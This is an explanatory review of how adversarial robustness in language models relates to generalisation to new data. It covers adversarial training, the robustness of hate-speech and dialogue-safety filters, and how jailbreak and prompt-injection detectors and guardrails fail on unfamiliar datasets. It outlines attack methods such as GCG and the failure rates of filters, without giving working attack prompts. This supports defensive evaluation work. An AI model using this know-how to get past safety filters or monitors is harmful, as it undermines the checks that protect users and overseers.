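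The filtered model's low score on altered text mostly reflects its low accuracy on clean text. It got only 62.6% of the unaltered SNLI examples right, and the edits did not lower that score, whereas they lowered the ordinary model's by about ten points. BAE needed slightly fewer queries against the filtered model. Filtering made the model much less accurate on SNLI, but there is little evidence that it made the remaining correct answers more fragile.

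For question answering, Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six datasets from other sources, including school exams and biomedical articles. The scores are exact-match percentages.

| Training (question answering) | Clean | Out-of-domain | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| Five extra datasets | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
| Edited copies | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
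| Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

Here, filtering lowered all three scores. Adding datasets raised the out-of-domain score by almost ten points but the score on altered text by only 1.4. More varied training data evidently helps a model much more with new sources than with small edits.

Across the five training methods, the correlation between out-of-domain scores and scores on altered text is −0.88 for NLI and +0.87 for question answering (calculated from the tables). Both figures depend largely on one extreme case, the filtered model. With only five methods, neither correlation is a good guide to how another method would perform.

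Gokhale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robustness is positively correlated with out-of-domain generalisation. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits on between 10% and 100% of a set of 10,000 images, with and without filtering, and found that the two measures rose together. But they varied the amount of training data, and more data can improve each measure separately. When they compared training methods on the digits, the most robust method, which trains on adversarial perturbations, had an out-of-domain accuracy of 53.2%, while the best accuracy of any method was 68.7%. They also consider their results consistent with the theorem by Yi and colleagues, though the theorem covers only data close to the training distribution.

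### Gains beyond clean accuracy

Clean accuracy can also produce a misleading correlation. A model that is better at its task will usually do better on new data too, whether or not it is any less sensitive to the change of source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore compares each model's accuracy on new data with what its clean accuracy would predict. If $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

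$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, if its clean accuracy is low. The paper therefore also measures relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on new data when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

$$\tau=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)$$

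Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy score 60% on new data, and those with 90% score 75%. If the trend is a straight line, each extra point of clean accuracy predicts 1.5 extra points on new data. (The paper fits its line on a transformed scale.) A developer starts with an ordinary model that scores 90% on clean data and 75% on new data, and tries three changes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | New data | Predicted | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
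|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 | |
| Change A | 92% | 78% | 78% | 0 | +3 |
| Change B | 82% | 68% | 63% | +5 | −7 |
| Change C | 90% | 79% | 75% | +4 | +4 |

Change A makes the model better at the task, so its improvement on new data is expected. Change B makes the model less sensitive to the new source but worse overall. Only change C improves both measures, which is the paper's criterion for a useful method.

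*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* covers 204 image models in 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial examples, often gave little or no robustness to natural differences between datasets. Most methods designed to improve robustness did not help with natural differences. The main exception was training on larger datasets.

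For text, the closest equivalent is a study of question answering, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, in which Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created new test sets in the style of SQuAD. Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost little or nothing.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Most fine-tuned models followed one trend, so their SQuAD score was enough to predict their average score on the other datasets. Models trained with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings during training, or with RXF, a similar method, followed the same trend. They did no better on new domains than their SQuAD scores predicted.

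This counts against the idea that adversarial training has a special benefit for generalisation. But it is only a partial test, because Awadalla and colleagues did not attack the models. FreeLB with its usual small perturbations gives limited protection against word substitutions, so these models may not have been very robust.

The models above the trend were those that had learned less from SQuAD. Some received only instructions, and others saw a few examples in the prompt. Among GPT models fine-tuned on 16 to 1,024 examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model the quirks of one dataset along with the task. Still, the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best model that learned from its prompt, and it scored over ten points higher on SQuAD. A developer would have had no reason to choose the prompted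 model over the fine-tuned one for its higher effective robustness.

### Pretraining and size

Pretraining is a plausible common cause of robustness and generalisation. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and related models with older models that start from pretrained embeddings of single words. For one task, rating how similar two sentences are, they trained models on photo captions and tested them on video captions. The score of an older type of network fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on NLI examples from telephone calls scored 81.4% on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

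According to Hendrycks and colleagues, higher clean accuracy does not fully explain better generalisation, because more accurate models do not always have a smaller performance gap between familiar and new data. The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain it either, since the older GloVe word embeddings were trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, and BERT on only about three billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the variety of the text and the method of pretraining both matter.

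Pretraining also seems to help a little against attacks, since BERT was slightly more accurate than an older convolutional network on film-review sentences altered by TextFooler. In a study of both kinds of model, pretraining alone could produce a positive correlation between accuracy under attack and out-of-domain accuracy, even though BERT is still easy to fool.

Size has a weaker effect. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have a smaller performance gap between two sets of film reviews. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared models on eight GLUE tasks and 15 test sets from other sources. On average, the models lost about 20% of their score on the new sources. The largest T5 model lost 17.0%, and the smallest, with a twelfth as many parameters, lost 18.6%. The type of model mattered more than its size, as ELECTRA-large lost 16.3%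 and BERT-large lost 21.0% despite being almost exactly the same size. People given instructions and a few familiar examples scored 87.1 on the original tasks and 80.1 on the new sources, a loss of about 8%.

Four of these models also have scores on AdvGLUE, the benchmark of altered texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the large version of each.

| Model | New sources (GLUE-X) | Altered texts (AdvGLUE) |
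|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| T5 | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | 71.6 | 50.2 |
| BERT | 65.8 | 33.7 |

BERT ranks last on both benchmarks, but the order of the other three models differs between them. ELECTRA did best on new sources but scored 15 points lower than T5 on altered texts. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but a developer who picked the one with the highest out-of-domain accuracy would not have got the most robust one.

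Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters on six classification tasks. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten words or word pieces to the end of a text and uses gradients to improve them over many rounds. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam emails, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Accuracy on unaltered emails was at least 98% for both the smallest and the largest model, so it did not indicate how robust a model was.

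Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

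Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more computation, even against adversarially trained models. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation for a model of a given size, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually pass to the defender in models larger than any they studied.

Adversarial training also protected models against some attacks they had not been trained on. Models trained against GCG became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. When the attacker inserted the text 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning, much like Jia and Liang's retrained system. Howe and colleagues did not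 test whether their adversarially trained models did better on spam or reviews from new sources.

### Easy and hard tests of generalisation

A correlation also depends on the choice of out-of-domain test. If every good model scores almost as well on the new data as on the old, the test can show little benefit from robustness. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in many popular tests. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from research papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned their 19 models on the training sets. For 14 pairs with an out-of-domain test, at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and no more than three points lower on the new data. They advise against using these pairs to study generalisation in fine-tuned models.

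Many challenge sets remained difficult for the same models. The table gives the best score among models with at least 85% accuracy on the task's ordinary test.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film reviews edited to reverse their verdict (contrast set) | 95.7% |
| HANS, word overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, the two narrower rules | 70.3% and 71.2% |
| SNLI pairs edited by people | 82.9% |
| ANLI, rounds 1 to 3 | 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% |
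| PAWS (paraphrase pairs that share most of their words) | 50.9% |

Sentiment classifiers did well, but NLI and paraphrase models did not. A model that succeeded on a new source could therefore still be using shortcuts. Larger models generally passed more CheckList tests, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by ten points or more from one size to the next. Better data helped in one case, where a model with 11 billion parameters trained on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, no longer did much worse on any part of HANS than on its ordinary test. However, its accuracy on the ordinary test was only 78.3%.

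In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) responded to the same problem with a harder benchmark called BOSS. For each of five tasks, they looked for test sets that differ from the training data in source and meaning and cause a large drop in performance. The size of the drop depends heavily on the test set. A T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDB film reviews, slightly higher than on Amazon reviews, but 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset that includes sentences written to fool a model.

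BOSS includes both adversarial and ordinary test sets, so it can show whether a method helps with one or both. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with FreeLB on the three classification tasks.

| Task | Test set | Ordinary | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent (adversarial) | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| Sentiment | Film-review sentences | 75.2% | 76.7% |
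| Toxicity | AdvCivil (adversarial) | 57.5% | 63.6% |
| Toxicity | Tweets with implicit hate | 63.8% | 62.2% |
| Toxicity | Machine-written comments | 68.8% | 68.0% |
| NLI | ANLI (adversarial) | 36.2% | 36.1% |
| NLI | Contracts | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| NLI | WANLI | 63.3% | 63.6% |

FreeLB's largest gain was six points on AdvCivil, which consists of comments altered by automatic attacks. On the other two toxicity tests, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Its average gain on the six sets not marked as adversarial was 0.2 points, and most of the changes were small. The AdvCivil gain is uncertain because another table in the paper lists ordinary fine-tuning's score on that set as 50.7% instead of 57.5%.

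Yuan and colleagues also varied the model's size, the amount of training data and the length of training, to see how performance on familiar and new data changed together. In most cases both rose. As accuracy on MultiNLI improved, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose, perhaps because models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. For toxicity, models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models relied more on shortcuts, which the attacks removed.

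The mix of labels may be a simpler explanation for the toxicity result. A prompted version of LLaMA scored 89.7% on the ordinary comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil, while another model, T0, scored 10.6% and 80.9%. One would expect these scores if LLaMA almost always answered "not toxic", T0 almost always answered "toxic", and toxic comments made up about a tenth of the ordinary set and four fifths of AdvCivil. A classifier that became less likely to label comments toxic would then gain on ordinary comments and lose on AdvCivil, even if it relied on shortcuts as much as before. FreeLB lost 1.5 points on ordinary comments and gained six on AdvCivil, which could come from the opposite shift.

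### Comparing the two within language models

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked whether methods for one kind of robustness help with the other. They used Llama 2 with seven and 13 billion parameters and Mixtral, a larger model. They didn't change the models' weights, but added steps in which the model itself edits the input. One method, designed against attacks, removes suspicious words. The other, designed for new domains, rewrites a text to resemble familiar examples.

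Removing suspicious words lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy on film-review sentences with an altered prompt from 77.4% to 58.3%, but raised its accuracy on product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. It raised Mixtral's accuracy on both, from 80.2% to 85.5% on the film reviews and from 80.7% to 84.7% on the product reviews. Overall, Yang, Tab and colleagues report no correlation between the two kinds of robustness for the smaller Llama model, a negative correlation for the larger one and a positive correlation for Mixtral.

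The evidence for these correlations is too weak to show a difference between the models. Each correlation comes from three or four methods per test, with the scores rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. For Mixtral, this makes a 4.3-point range on Flipkart look as wide as a 16.3-point range on the altered prompts. The Flipkart test has only 300 reviews, so the standard error of each score is about two points. The medical test has 100 cases, and one of its accuracies is probably a misprint, because it is listed as 60% with a recall of 16%, while accuracy and recall are identical everywhere else in that table. Yang, Tab and colleagues attribute the negative correlation largely to one benchmark and ask for larger tests.

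### Does protection survive a change of source?

A forum that adversarially trains its filter also needs the protection to work on new kinds of posts. That requires high accuracy under attack on new data, which is different from high accuracy on new data without an attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy under attack for 706 image classifiers. It fell substantially when the images came from another source or had defects such as blur or fog. For the most robust model on one dataset, it fell from 70.8% to 44.5%. But the ranking of models mostly stayed the same, so accuracy under attack on familiar images was a good predictor of accuracy under attack on new ones.

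The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this result alongside BOSS, but it comes from images and concerns only how well protection against attacks holds up. In the same data, a model trained to cope with image defects generalised well without being robust. Its accuracy on the shifted images was 83.5%, compared with 76.0% for the most robust model, but its accuracy on familiar images under attack was 1%. Many of the shifted images had the kinds of defect it was trained for, which gave it an advantage.

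## What happens with abuse and safety filters?

Filters for abusive comments and for hostile prompts sent to language models need both robustness and generalisation. Some users try to get past them, and the topics and wording of everyone else's messages keep changing. A change in ordinary messages can do as much damage as an attack by making a filter flag harmless text.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages are hostile, and that a filter catches 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 hostile messages and 990 harmless ones, so 48% of its alarms are correct (its precision). If a new topic raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the filter flags 4,950 harmless messages and its precision falls to 15%, while its recall stays at 90%. A test that contains only hostile messages measures only recall, so it would not detect this drop in precision.

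### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowd workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages and asked workers to fool the new version, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Workers could score up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the classifier became harder to fool.

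For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a model to fool. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, for offensive messages.

| Test | Wikipedia comments only | Ordinary messages added | Adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

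The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages because every one of them had fooled it. Adding adversarial messages to the training data helped most on other adversarial messages. It also helped on ordinary offensive messages, though less than adding ordinary ones did. It lowered the score on Wikipedia comments, much as training on questions written to fool BERT lowered scores on ordinary questions.

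The lower Wikipedia score comes entirely from false alarms. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the retrained classifier caught about 45 more than the original and raised about 205 more false alarms. The workers had looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, so none of their messages trained the classifier not to flag harmless ones. The harmless messages in the other two tests all came from one collection of friendly conversations, which also supplied training data, so those tests provide little evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

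The best classifier was also less robust when workers could reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message, and their average score against it rose from 1.6 to 2.89. Some replies are offensive only because of what came before them, and this classifier saw only the reply. After training on such replies, BERT had an F1 score of 66.4 when it also read the conversation and 59.0 when it didn't.

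### Hate speech and HateCheck

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write hateful text that a RoBERTa model would miss and harmless text that it would flag. The model was first trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. From the second round on, half of the new entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, as in a contrast set. After four rounds, the dataset had 41,255 entries. The share that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues think these figures understate the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled.

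The models were also tested on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases covering 18 kinds of hateful statement and 11 kinds of harmless text that resembles hate speech. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. Answering "hateful" every time would score 69%, so the hateful and harmless cases need separate scores. The second model got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless cases than the first model. The fourth got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right.

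HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate-speech models, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. Twenty-one entries matched a HateCheck case apart from capitals and punctuation. That is too few to explain the gain, but similar cases with different wording could have helped too. The model also scored substantially lower on text from annotators whose work was not in its training data, even though all annotators followed the same guidelines. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from such annotators.

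Gains from training on HateCheck itself can be narrow. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on ordinary tweets and then on parts of HateCheck. Accuracy rose on identity groups they had left out of the training data, and on kinds of case they had left out if related kinds remained. It did not improve when they left out a whole class of related cases, such as all those with negation. Scores on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

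Some of the damage came from new shortcuts, such as treating unusual spelling as a sign of hate. All of HateCheck's cases with unusual spelling are hateful, because its designers wanted to test whether models miss them. One model gave a harmless tweet about a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters, a 98.5% probability of being harmless before training on HateCheck and 1.4% afterwards.

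### Leaving one dataset out

Newer safety filters check the prompts that people and programs send to language models. They look for harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as an email). Developers often train and test these filters on a mixture of public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates their test results.

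Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier is simple and takes as input 4,096 numbers from inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it processes a prompt. Researchers usually test such a classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the samples together, split them into five parts, and test the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Every test prompt is new to the classifier, but it has trained on other prompts from the same datasets.

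Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes only how the tester divides the data:

1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as a collection of office emails.
2. Train a new classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then combine the results.

Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 to set aside in turn. The main measure is AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random harmless one $x^-$:

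$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\left[s(x^+)>s(x^-)\right]$$

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out of training, so the classifier ranked 8.8% of the pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. The 0.912 could be somewhat low because it combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale. But accuracy on single datasets, which does not have this problem, fell too. The table covers the six datasets that come with their own held-out tests.

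| Dataset | Contents | Held-out test | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Malicious and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Malicious and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Malicious and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Malicious and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

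The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's held-out test has only 116 prompts, so the small gap between its two figures could be due to chance. The Enron result matters most for false alarms. The classifier flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails after training on others from the same collection, and 17.4% without that training.

AUC also fell for classifiers built on three other language models, from at least 0.998 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.845 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B. The failures differed between models. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of these injections and the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

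### Shortcuts that identify the dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless samples. A classifier can therefore label an Enron email "harmless" from its layout alone. Datasets are easy to recognise, since a separate classifier named the right one of the 18 in 96.6% of cases. Single-label datasets are only part of the explanation, because accuracy on five datasets with a more even mixture of labels was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out.

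To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features that ideally each correspond to one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight that the full classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier but only 0.4 when the Enron emails are left out. Its retention is at most 0.2, so most of its apparent value came from those emails. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met this definition. Stricter and looser thresholds gave between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

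Eight of the 14 features were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts, so a developer who checked only this difference would have trusted them as signs of an attack. But one of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the fall in performance. Removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because other features carry the same information. Removing the internal signals that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random signals made almost no difference. This suggests that the signals identifying a dataset partly overlap with those identifying an attack, which would make it hard to remove the first without losing some of the second.

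Seven attempted remedies changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. One of them, domain-adversarial training, trains the classifier so that a second network cannot predict which dataset a prompt came from, and despite its name is not a defence against attacks.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

A classifier with a good AUC can still perform poorly at a false-alarm rate that users would accept. On datasets left out of training, Fomin's main classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at the usual threshold. Reducing false alarms to 0.4% lowered the share of jailbreaks caught to 20.4%. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a threshold chosen on familiar text may give a very different false-alarm rate on new text.

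Existing filters have the same trade-off. A detector from ProtectAI caught only 8% of the prompt injections hidden in other material and flagged 4.2% of harmless samples. Another, from Deepset, caught over 99.9% of these injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless samples. Changing the instructions for a language model used as a filter raised the share caught from 11% to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

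### Can a test full of attacks be an ordinary test?

If a filter's training and test prompts come from the same attack collections, its score estimates ordinary accuracy on those collections, even though the prompts are hostile. The people who wrote the prompts were usually trying to fool a language model, and nobody searched for wording that this particular filter would miss. Testing on a dataset left out of training measures out-of-domain accuracy, not accuracy under attack. Fomin makes the same distinction and cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

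Test results also depend on which part of the data is new. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a detector could do well on this test by flagging anything unlike that pool. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so zero false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3% for that pool and gives no limit for other text.

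Public collections of attacks can also be less varied than their size suggests. According to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several of them repeat old templates, so a filter that looks for a few keywords scores well on them but misses new attacks and flags legitimate text. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a small detector that did well on data like its training data but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on a dataset left out of training.

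Newer evaluations try to fix both problems. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, to measure false alarms directly. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on curated harmless prompts and on others closer to real traffic, after removing any that overlap with the prompts used for calibration. One published set of attacks was largely the same request repeated, so its researchers built a version with 850 different requests.

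### From 91.0% to 33.8%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The small number of new prompts gives the lower score a margin of error of about eight points, which is far too small to explain the 57-point drop.

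The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts (135 of 145) than the public set (about 800 of 1,300), so a filter that allows nearly everything is less accurate on the new set even if it is no worse at detecting harm there. Young reports each filter's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate its accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set.

| Filter | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
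|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The results are given as ranges because the number of harmless new prompts that each filter got right is unknown. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's fall is just as large, but the 26-point gap for LlamaGuard, Meta's filter, almost disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends judging filters mainly by the size of this gap, but the gap partly measures how readily a filter allows everything.

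The new prompts were also harder. Young wrote them to be less openly harmful than the public ones, and acknowledges that this may have favoured kinds of attack expected to succeed. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy Qwen3Guard would lose on new prompts of the same difficulty as the old ones.

Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public test prompts, a problem called contamination, but says the results cannot prove it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measured the effect for a different filter, whose training data overlapped with some of its tests. The filter caught 99.6% of the attacks in the affected category of one test. Removing that category lowered its recall on the whole test only from 80.6% to 78.4%. Contamination may not explain even this small drop, because removing the category also removed a whole kind of attack.

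### The same harm in a new format

Filters now also have to check long conversations and logs of what AI agents do. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard to give the versions of each case similar internal representations.

The filter's average F1 score rose from 23.6 to 68.7 across agent logs in an unfamiliar layout and two tests where it has to apply a written policy. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, its score fell by only 0.35 points on average. Most of the gain came from the varied training data, since training on the same data without the special method raised the average to 55.7.

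The average gap between the filter's confidence and its accuracy also fell from 43 to 8 points, which helps a developer decide which cases to send to a person. But the main results don't include false-alarm rates, and a filter can have a fairly high F1 score despite many false alarms. If half of the examples in a test were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7. Pham and colleagues describe the improvement as generalisation to new formats and do not claim that it extends to new kinds of harm. They did not search again for inputs that would fool the filter after retraining it.
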